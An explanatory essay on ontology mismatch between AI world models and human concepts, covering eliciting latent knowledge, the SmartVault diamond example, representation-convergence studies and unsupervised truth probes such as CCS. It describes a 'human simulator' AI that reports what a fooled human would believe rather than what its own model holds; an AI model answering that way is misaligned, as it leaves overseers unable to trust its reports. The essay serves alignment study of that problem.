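# What counts as a true answer when an AI's world model and the asker's concepts diverge

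## What does it mean for an AI's concepts to diverge from ours?

Ontology mismatch occurs when an AI and the people who question it divide the world into different objects and properties, so their terms do not correspond one to one. A person who asks whether a patient is sick, or whether a diamond is still in its vault, is using human categories. The AI has to work out its answer from the categories it learned in training, and where these differ from the person's, it is not obvious what a correct answer would be.

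Philosophers of science know the difficulty well, because successive theories of heat or matter describe the same world in different vocabularies. In AI research, it comes up mainly within the problem of how to train a system to report what it knows, including things its users cannot see for themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation.

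### World models, variables and words

A world model is an agent's internal account of what states the world can be in, how likely they are and what observations they produce. The idea goes back at least to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world and use them to try out actions in advance. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory found no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines one as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how an agent's actions affect the change. That definition doesn't specify which objects and quantities the model should contain.

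Those contents, the model's objects, properties and variables, are its ontology. A street map has roads and junctions in its ontology, while a geological map of the same town has chalk and clay, and both maps can be accurate. Two models can differ in this way even if they make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from two agents who agree on the probability of everything they both observe but explain it by different hidden quantities. So predicting well does not guarantee that an AI has our concepts, although Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts largely converge in practice.

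A hidden quantity of this sort is a latent variable, which the asker cannot observe directly and must infer. People see the rolls of a die and infer its bias. Astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use Neptune to make the point that a variable is latent only relative to a particular observer. When Galle looked, he could observe the planet, but it was still latent for every other astronomer. Friedl and colleagues argue that "eliciting latent knowledge" should mean eliciting knowledge of what is latent for the asker, whether or not the AI can observe it.

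Much of this research represents world models as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a graph whose nodes are variables. Arrows run from each variable to the ones that depend on it directly, and every node has a table of probabilities for its values given the values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the relevant entry from each table gives the probability of any full set of values. For example, a small net might have an arrow from sunshine to a thermometer reading. If half of all days are sunny, and the thermometer reads high on 80 per cent of sunny days and 20 per cent of the others, then a high reading raises the probability of sunshine from 50 to 80 per cent, even if nobody has observed the sun. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the AI and the human both reason this way, but with different nets. They expect real systems to be much messier, but they see no reason why a sound method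 should fail in this simpler case.

Reference is the relation between a word and what it picks out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes it metaphorically as words "hooking onto" things in the world. A sentence's truth conditions are the ways the world must be for the sentence to be true, and in simple sentences a word contributes its reference to those conditions. The same encyclopedia's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) gives the example "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States", which is true but becomes false if "John McCain" replaces "Barack Obama". Only the name has changed, so the difference must come from the man each name stands for. Some names, such as "Santa Claus", seem to refer to someone but arguably pick out nobody.

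Reference is a relation between a word and the world, while an ontology is part of a model, so the word "diamond" could still refer to diamonds even if an AI had no variable for them.

### Three grades of divergence

In the mildest case, the AI's model agrees with ours but is more detailed, and the human term is a simple function of the AI's terms. Christiano and colleagues imagine a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The owner's model has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The AI's model may instead have a node for each position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. To answer the owner, the system can search the positions for the diamond and check which of the owner's options covers its location.

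The example is easy partly because "diamond" is already one of the values that a position can take. If the AI's model held only atoms or fields, the function would have to identify the diamond as well as locate it. Christiano and colleagues describe how a question like "How many people are in the room?" could need a longer and longer function as layers of rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields come between the two models. The longer function may still give an equally definite answer.

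Translation is less definite when the AI divides the world into different things than we do. A human who says how many things are in a bag counts rigid objects. Suppose the AI tracks small parts, which can join, separate and pass gradually from one whole to another. Its model may specify the position of every part but leave the count open until somebody chooses a rule for how firmly parts must hold together to make one thing. Every sensible rule gives the same count for a bag of marbles, but for two lumps of wet clay that have begun to stick, one rule gives one thing and another gives two. Each rule gives a translation map from the AI's states to human counts, and ordinary use of the word "thing" has never settled which map is right for the clay.

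In a more extreme divergence, a term on one side has no counterpart on the other. People with no concept of bacteria might question an AI whose model includes them. They see that Alice is sick and attribute it to chance, because sickness is unpredictable in their model. The AI can use the bacteria in her lungs to compute whether she is sick, but the people have no word for bacteria and so can't ask about them. An AI can also lack a concept that people have. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from alien principles about memes and sociology, with no reference to what individual people believe or prefer. Its model would not represent what a particular voter wants, although the voter does want something. This differs from the case of "phlogiston", a word that turned out to refer to nothing in the world.

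A missing concept can also disturb the concepts that both sides share. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for a contradiction that arises when an unobserved concept makes familiar concepts relate to one another in ways that the existing ontology cannot accommodate. They report detecting such contradictions in the internal representations of foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind much of current AI. When they added the missing concept to an interpretable model, its representations of the other concepts shifted around the new one. If they are right, translating term by term and leaving blanks for missing concepts may go wrong even for the terms that seemed to match.

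These grades are idealisations, and one system could show all three on different questions. Christiano and colleagues find it useful to picture clean physical cases, where one side thinks in terms of atoms and the other in terms of rigid bodies, but they consider such cases unlikely. They worry far more about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's internal categories are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not look like abstractions to a human.

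### The world, the AI's belief and the human verdict

Even when an AI's concepts translate into ours without trouble, "correct" can mean several things. Suppose the SmartVault's owner asks where the diamond is. A robber has fooled the camera with a false image, taken the diamond and handed it to an accomplice, who has already flown abroad with it. The owner, watching the screen, sees the diamond on its pedestal. The AI's model includes the break-in but not the accomplice. It assigns a 70 per cent probability to the diamond being in the robber's pack, 20 per cent to it being abroad and 10 per cent to it being in the vault.

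The truthful answer to where the diamond is would be "out of the country", because that matches the world. The honest answer would be "inside a robber's pack", the most probable location according to the AI's model. A human would conclude from the visible evidence that the diamond is "inside the SmartVault", and Christiano and colleagues call an AI that gives this answer a human simulator. If the camera had worked and the diamond had stayed put, all three answers would have been the same, and nobody could have told from the reply which kind of answer the AI was trained to give.

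Friedl and colleagues define truthfulness and honesty exactly. Let Y be the variable in question and D the answer that the AI gives. An answer is truthful when it states the value that Y really has:

D = y is truthful if and only if Y = y.

An answer is honest when it states the value that the AI's own model makes most probable. With P for the probabilities in that model and o for everything the AI observes:

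D = y is honest if and only if P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′.

This standard is modest because, with three possible values, an answer can be honest even if the model gives it a probability of only 34 per cent. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge other readings, on which an honest agent would report its degrees of confidence or an average over the possible values. They choose the best guess partly because current language models mostly make plain assertions. They use "belief" to mean only what the model represents as probable, without claiming that an AI has a mind or consciousness.

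An honest answer can be false because the speaker's information is imperfect or because the speaker's model of the world is wrong. Friedl and colleagues illustrate both cases with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, so he occasionally repeats a wrong call, though nobody in his position could have done better. Another has linesmen who are always right, but he wrongly believes that somebody has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent that observes enough to determine the answer gives honest answers that are also true. This is a large part of the appeal of honesty as a goal, because developers cannot make an AI omniscient, but a very capable AI that reported its best guesses would usually be right.

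In the proof, Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI's model and the true description of the environment share one set of variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This matters a great deal for ontology mismatch because both formulas contain Y. If the AI's model has no such variable, P(Y = y | o) has no value until something connects Y to the variables the model does have. For the diamond, the connection can be found by looking through positions. For the clay, somebody has to choose it. For the voter in a model without individual preferences, there may be nothing to connect to. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask what it would even mean to answer honestly about a variable "which does not map to anything in your world model". The human verdict avoids this problem because people reach it in their own terms, which makes it an easier target than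 either of the others.

### When the answerer knows more than the questioner

A questioner who can look inside the vault can catch a wrong answer and correct it. Developers rely on this kind of checking when they train a system by rewarding answers they judge correct. But they can judge only by what they observe. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, developers train an AI to answer questions about weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. They can check its answers about temperature against the report. They have no measurement of sunshine, so they can only compare answers about it with their own guess.

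The AI may know more because it has access to more data, as Galle did with his telescope. It may also draw better conclusions from the same data. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera feed and LiDAR readings (distance measurements by laser) to a human operator. The operator has the same data as the drone but cannot interpret the LiDAR readings, which are a cloud of points, and the drone may estimate the size and distance of objects much better. More raw data would not close this gap. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues think that extra cameras in the SmartVault are worth having, but that sufficiently sophisticated plans may defeat them too.

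Vocabulary causes a different problem, because people made their words for a coarser picture of the world. "Sick" works well when the evidence is coughs and fevers. But suppose Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never cause symptoms, and the AI's model represents all of this. Answering "yes" or "no" to whether she is sick would leave out detail that the model represents precisely. A finer model can distinguish more such cases, and in each one someone has to decide whether the word applies, which no speaker has had to do before. Christiano and colleagues set border cases aside and count an answer as a failure only if it is unambiguously wrong about something plain, such as a report that the diamond is safe after a thief has taken it. This gives researchers a definite target but leaves open what the right answer about Alice would be.

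The two difficulties make each other worse. Suppose an AI reports three things in a bag where its owner expected two. By opening the bag, the owner can soon tell whether the AI has miscounted or has grouped the parts by a different rule. Without looking inside, the owner can't tell whether the answer "three" comes from a false belief, dishonesty or a different meaning of "thing".

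## How different are the concepts of present AI systems?

The clay, the bacteria and the alien sociology are thought experiments, but researchers can also examine the inside of existing networks and compare them with one another and with people. They have found that networks trained separately often treat the same things as alike, but that a network can also predict its data almost perfectly without using the quantities people would use to explain that data.

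### Do networks converge?

A neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers. These numbers have meaning only within that network, so researchers can't compare two networks number by number. Instead, they check whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that this pattern becomes more alike across networks as they grow more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. They suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, and human concepts approximate the same model, ontology mismatch should shrink as AI improves. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that researchers do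 not agree on what the networks converge to.

Much of the dispute is about measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons the usual similarity scores are too high for large networks. The first is width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each input. When the lists are long and the test inputs few, two unrelated networks look somewhat similar by chance. The second is depth. Each layer computes a new representation, and since nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, while two 40-layer networks allow 1,600, so the deeper pair has many more chances of getting a high score by luck.

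To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data. The test designed by Huh and colleagues uses 1,024 images, each with a matching text. If a vision network and a language network really organise the same things alike, pairing the images with the wrong texts should destroy the match. Gröger and colleagues ran the whole procedure on shuffled pairs, including the choice of the best layer, and set a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed at most 5 per cent of the time. If s is the raw score and s_max the highest possible score, the calibrated score is:

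s_cal = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

With a maximum of 1, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if the threshold is 0.1, and 0 if the threshold is 0.5 or more.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Global measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities among all the inputs at once. Raw CKA scores rose with the capability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration the correlation fell to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. Other measures compare only neighbours. One counts how many of the ten inputs closest to a given input are the same in both networks. The overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent, whatever the networks' width. For this measure the correlation stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours,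 but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on these neighbourhoods.

The stronger hypothesis may still be true. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the global trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

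Some of the similarity may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The trained models had a CKA similarity of 0.612, while untrained models with random parameters had 0.864. The trained models converged mainly in their early processing of the input, and most strongly on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues distrust, so these figures are better evidence that a high raw score is easy to get than that training makes models' concepts diverge.

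Even if two networks agreed perfectly about which inputs are neighbours, that would not show that they share an ontology. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity is too weak a criterion for determining what a network represents, and suggests studying how the network uses its representations in a task. For example, two networks could both represent two bags of clay lumps as similar but group the parts by different rules when counting them.

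These studies also don't include any systems beyond human level. The language models in the 204 pairs belong to families that first appeared in 2022 and 2023, and they learned from text written by people, which is full of human categories. A trend among such models is weak evidence about a system that knows far more than the people who wrote its training data.

### Good predictions without Newton's forces

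Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets from the geometry of their orbits. Isaac Newton explained the same orbits by masses and forces, which also let him solve other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the mechanics that explain them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict where each planet would go next. The transformer was small by current standards, with 109 million parameters, but it predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean that the predictions account for all the variation).

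The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet. If it had already been using masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and its estimates of the rest were poor. To find out what law its outputs followed, they trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that fitted its outputs best. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law for every sample.

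The network may still contain something like a force, because the test measures how a network extrapolates from new examples, and a network could carry information that it fails to use. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another, so Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict every orbit and the training task did not require a force variable. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure to missing inductive biases, the built-in preferences that guide how a network generalises from its data. As Vafa and colleagues note, an earlier network of a different kind recovered the law from orbital data, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

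The board game Othello gives a better idea of what such networks learn instead. Players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares, and the networks in this experiment saw only lists of moves. Let φ(x) be the board that results from a list of moves x. The researchers gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few labelled examples, and recorded its output m(x) for other lists. They then computed two scores:

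R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

The first score is high if the network gives the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same board. The second score is high if it tends to give different labels when the boards differ. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.703 on the first and 0.624 on the second, while an untrained one scored 0.708 and 0.843. For four other types of network, training raised the first score but lowered the second.

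Yet about 90 per cent of the trained networks' top predictions were legal moves. When the researchers trained a network further to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The network seems to have distinguished positions that allow different next moves, but merged many that allow the same ones. Every board settles which player has more pieces along the edge, but someone who asked the network about this might be relying on a distinction it had partly discarded.

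These were fairly small networks, each trained on a single task. Large language models are trained on human writing about forces and board games, so the failures may not carry over to them. But the orbit experiment illustrates Wentworth and Lorell's starting point, that accurate prediction does not determine which hidden quantities a model uses.

### Human categories in language models

Language models learn from human writing, so we would expect their categories to be closer to ours. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested this using three psychology studies from the 1970s in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as "bird" and "furniture". They grouped the same items by how close their representations were in each of more than 40 language models, which had 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They then compared these groups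 with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The score was about 0.55 at the models' best layers. BERT-large, a 2018 model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, so size does not explain the result.

The match was much weaker within a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation was to the representation of its category's name, then compared the resulting ranking with people's typicality ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2, and even BERT reached only 0.38. The layers that separated categories best matched the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

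Typicality matters for answering questions because the hard cases are the atypical ones. A model and a person could agree about every ordinary illness and still disagree about Alice, who has a few harmless bacteria in her lungs. However, the study compares distances between internal representations and does not ask the models any questions. A model with a low correlation might well answer "robin" if asked which bird was more typical. Shani and colleagues needed access to these representations, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

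### What a model can put into words

If a model could report everything it represents, people could ask it how its concepts differ from theirs. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) investigated which internal representations a model can report, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the work with a comparison to the brain, where circuits adjust our posture without our noticing, while we can describe a plan or a mental image.

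For each token in a model's vocabulary (a word or piece of a word), the Jacobian lens finds a direction in the space of the model's internal states. Pushing the state along this direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that token now or later. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity.

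A small part of the model's representation of a concept largely controls what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of a sport, and the direction for "soccer" was active just before it answered "Soccer". When they swapped in the direction for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representations of various concepts into the part made up of such directions, usually 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Replacing the small part with another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Replacing the remainder, at equal strength, did so in 5 per cent.

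The other nine tenths need not consist of concepts foreign to us. Gurnee and colleagues found that much of it is low-level bookkeeping, for instance about syntax. Other information moves into the reportable part when somebody asks for it. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed length, it broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers were active among the token directions. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers became active there and the model answered "46". Information can therefore guide a model's behaviour without being reportable at that moment.

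A model's report can also conflict with the rest of its processing. The researchers replaced a model's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it answered questions about a Spanish passage. The model then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The definition of an honest answer assumes that the AI's model has a single probability for each possible answer. In this experiment, whether the network seemed to treat the passage as Spanish or French depended on the task. The conflict was artificial, but it suggests that "what the AI's own model holds most probable" may be ambiguous in a real network.

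The lens can't show whether the remainder includes concepts that people lack, because it has only one direction for each existing token. Even "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up only as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection". A concept with no human name could be missing from the readout or spread across words that seem unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues found some readouts they could not interpret, and they do not know whether these are noise or content they failed to recognise.

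### Can people learn the missing concepts?

People may be able to learn concepts that an AI has and they lack. The best-known attempt used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for directions in its internal states that separated the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They kept those that helped a weaker version of the network improve and that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Four top grandmasters tried positions that illustrated the concepts and studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and all four then did better on new positions.

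This is evidence about a superhuman system, but it comes from only four players and a game whose board and rules they already shared with AlphaZero. Finding more of AlphaZero's moves also doesn't prove that the grandmasters acquired its concept, because they might have formed a different one that leads to the same moves. This hardly matters in chess, where the moves can be good either way. But when people ask about something hidden, two concepts that give the same answer in every case they can check might give different answers to their question.

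In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines need new words for each other's concepts. They want words general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey precise information. As a first demonstration, they taught a language model one new word for the length of its responses and another for their variety.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues developed a method of adding a new word to a model's vocabulary and training only that word's representation on examples of a concept. They then ask the model what the word means, and check its explanation by putting it into a prompt to see whether it produces the same behaviour as the word. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that look unrelated to the concept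 but have a similar effect on the model. Most of the new words stood for things people could already describe, such as flattery or wrong answers. The method shows that people can attach a word to a concept inside a model, but it provides much less evidence about whether they could come to understand a concept they had never had.

### Is there one ontology to compare?

All these comparisons may assume too much. Talk of an AI's ontology suggests that its thinking has two stages. The first, O, turns an input x into objects and properties, and the second, R, reasons about them to produce an output:

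F(x) = R(O(x))

Some alignment researchers doubt that neural networks categorise first and then reason. A network may keep forming abstractions all the way through, never moving from categorising to reasoning. Or there may be several places to draw the line between O and R, each giving a different ontology. Allowing the line to go anywhere would make the idea almost meaningless, since even a light sensor sorts the world into bright and dark. People may not think in two stages either.

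The evidence gives this objection some support. Vafa and colleagues found a different law of gravity for each sample of solar systems, which looks more like a collection of rules of thumb than a single theory. In the language models that Shani and colleagues tested, different layers best captured categories and typicality. However, Gurnee and colleagues found representations that behave like variables in a shared model. They replaced the direction for one concept with that for another, such as France with China, and tested whether the model's answers about its properties, such as capital, language and continent, changed to match. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the appropriate new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. So a language model may have something like an ontology for only some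 subjects.

The objection is weaker against systems whose designers train a world model separately and then train an agent to act on its outputs, because this creates a boundary between the two. But people may not recognise the variables at that boundary.

If the objection is right about ordinary networks, nobody will find a complete list of an AI's concepts and translate it entry by entry. But the owner of the SmartVault only needs a function of the network's internal states that gives the diamond's location, even when a thief has fooled the camera. Whether such a function exists can have a definite answer even if the network has no single ontology, and the answer may be yes for the diamond and no for the voter's wishes.

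## Which theory of truth can a training objective use?

A function that gives the diamond's location is useful only if the AI answers with it, and developers can train the AI to do so only if they have a signal that rewards it. Theories of truth may not supply that signal. Philosophers developed them to explain what makes an answer true, and such an explanation may not give developers a way to recognise a true answer.

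It helps to apply all the theories to the same question. In the bag example, two lumps of wet clay have begun to stick, and someone asks an AI whose model tracks only small parts whether there are two things in the bag.

### Labels taken from the world

The correspondence theory holds that a statement is true if it agrees with the facts. Aristotle gave an early version, in which we speak truly when we say of what is that it is. Developers can turn the theory into a simple training signal by collecting questions, looking up or measuring the answers, and rewarding the AI when its answers match.

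Developers have no labels for questions they can't check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, note that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, while one trained to please human raters may make errors that the raters can't detect. Developers could train only on questions they can check and hope that the AI stays truthful on the rest. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, think it is very unclear whether truthfulness would carry over. They compare people judging a far more capable AI to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

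Examining the clay more closely wouldn't settle the count, because the count stays open until somebody chooses a counting rule. A label of "yes" therefore depends on the labeller's rule as well as the state of the clay, and labellers with different rules would give the AI contradictory labels for the same facts. A correspondence theorist can rightly reply that there is a fact about the count under each rule, but someone still has to say which rule the question used.

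### The schema "snow is white"

In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski set a condition that any satisfactory definition of truth for a language must meet. For every sentence of the language, it must imply a statement of this form:

S is true if and only if p

Here S names the sentence and p is its translation into the language in which we state the definition. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. If both languages are English, the translation is trivial, and "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

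Deflationists think such statements cover more or less everything there is to say about truth. In their view, calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it, and the word "true" is useful mainly for generalising, as in "everything the witness said is true". Evans and colleagues take a minimal view of this kind because it is compatible with several more ambitious theories. Almost anyone can accept the schema, whatever else they believe about truth.

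It is also nearly useless as a training signal. Developers could reward an AI for giving the same answer to "Are there two things in the bag?" and "Is it true that there are two things in the bag?". But a human simulator could pass this test every time, and so could an AI that answers "no" to both questions whatever the bag contains. The reward would teach the AI how to use the word "true" without teaching it anything about the bag's contents.

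The schema also presupposes what the AI lacks. "There are two things in the bag" is true if and only if there are two things in the bag, and a person who reads this already understands the second half. An AI that tracks parts needs p in its own terms. Tarski required p to be a translation but did not explain how to find one, since he was defining truth for languages whose sentences he could already translate. (The later notion of truth in a model, which allows the same words to stand for different objects, raises the further question of whether anything makes one translation right.)

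### Searching for consistency

According to the coherence theory, a belief is true if it belongs to a comprehensive system of beliefs that fit together. A signal based on coherence needs no labels, because developers can check whether answers are consistent without knowing which are correct. Burns and colleagues built such a signal, using consistency as a clue to truth without claiming that truth consists in coherence. They expected that few features inside a language model, other than truth, would be consistent in this way.

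Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". The researchers turn each question into a pair of statements, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No", and record the model's internal state for each. They then subtract the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No", so that the two groups can't be told apart just by their last word. Finally, they train a small classifier, called a probe, on these states. The probe learns a single direction in the space of states and converts a statement's position along it into a probability p that the statement is true.

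The probe never sees a correct answer. For each question, training minimises the sum of two terms:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term penalises the probe unless at least one probability is close to zero. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04. If it gives 0.5 to both, they are 0 and 0.25. To answer a question, the researchers averaged the probability of "Yes" and one minus the probability of "No", which gives 0.85 in the first example. The loss does not determine whether a high number means "yes" or "no", so in their evaluations they picked whichever reading was more accurate.

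Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers when corrected for their bias towards one label. These averages leave out one model that had already trained on most of the datasets. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7 per cent, so CCS missed a good deal of the relevant information in the models' internal states.

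They also tried to separate what a model outputs from what it represents, by starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This didn't affect most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. UnifiedQA may have represented correct answers that it didn't output. But Burns and colleagues note that a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prefix may have lowered the model's accuracy simply because it was unusual.

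### What else is consistent

Bertrand Russell objected to the coherence theory in 1912 that a novelist with enough imagination could invent a past that fitted everything we know and was still not the real past. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved something similar about CCS. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Now take a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its two losses are:

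L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

L_confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The second line holds because h is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers is always zero. The probe's averaged answer is h. Therefore, a probe that counts letters and a probe that gives the true answer to every question both get a perfect score.

Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Take any probe and any set of answers we would like it to give. Wherever the probe disagrees with these answers, replace both of its probabilities by 1 minus their value, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The probe now gives the answers we chose, and its loss is exactly the same as before. (The proof uses a corrected confidence term, because the original slightly favours low probabilities.)

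The theorems show that the loss does not favor truth. They do not show that training will find such a probe, or that a single direction in the model's internal states could express it. What the probe learns therefore depends on which features are prominent in those states, and truth might be among the most prominent.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what happens when something else stands out. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, prompts containing film reviews, with "Banana" added to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to chance, 50 per cent. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

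A more realistic test added a sentence giving a fictional expert's opinion of each review, again at random. The probes then predicted the expert's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another test, the prompt described a character who dislikes capitalism and never admits that a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced the character's wrong answers about companies but were accurate on other topics. Two methods that ignore consistency and look only for the main way the internal states differ stayed accurate in this test.

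These prompts are artificial, and the probes were harder to mislead on one model that had been further trained to follow instructions, where the expert's opinion had to be repeated several times. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe might track only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the expert's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than what she believes. Either way, the experiments show that probes can have a low loss while tracking something other than the answer.

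The consistency term may not explain CCS's original success. In tests by Burns and colleagues, a method that kept the paired statements but used only the direction of greatest variation was right 70.1 per cent of the time, almost as often as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies would predict.

Later work has tried to remove the distractions. In CCS, subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, which is their wording. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the unstated assumption that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. Its remedy is to group similar internal states and normalise each group separately. If all the "Banana" prompts form one group and all the "Shed" prompts another, the difference between the words no longer stands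 out.

This helps with distractions that have nothing to do with the answer, but a human's beliefs are harder to rule out. Developers could add more logical rules, for instance that "A and B" is never more probable than A. These would eliminate the probe that counts letters, since its answers about related statements would soon contradict one another, but not a probe that reports what the SmartVault's owner believes. The owner thinks that the diamond is on its pedestal, that nobody has broken in and that the camera works, and these beliefs are consistent. Burns has suggested that a model would contain few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what many different groups believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

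In the clay example, consistency fails in a different way. One probe could follow a rule that counts the lumps as two, and another could follow a rule that counts them as one. Both could be confident and consistent, with zero loss. A third probe might give 0.5 to each answer because ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter, and it would incur the full penalty of 0.25. The confidence term builds in the assumption that every question has a definite answer. Burns and colleagues list questions without clear-cut answers as a case their method does not yet cover.

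### Usefulness and warrant

The pragmatists connected truth to what beliefs do for the people who hold them. William James wrote in *Pragmatism* (1907) that the true is "the expedient in the way of our thinking". A training signal along these lines would reward answers that turn out to be useful. Developers can already approximate this with users' ratings or success at the task the user needed the answer for.

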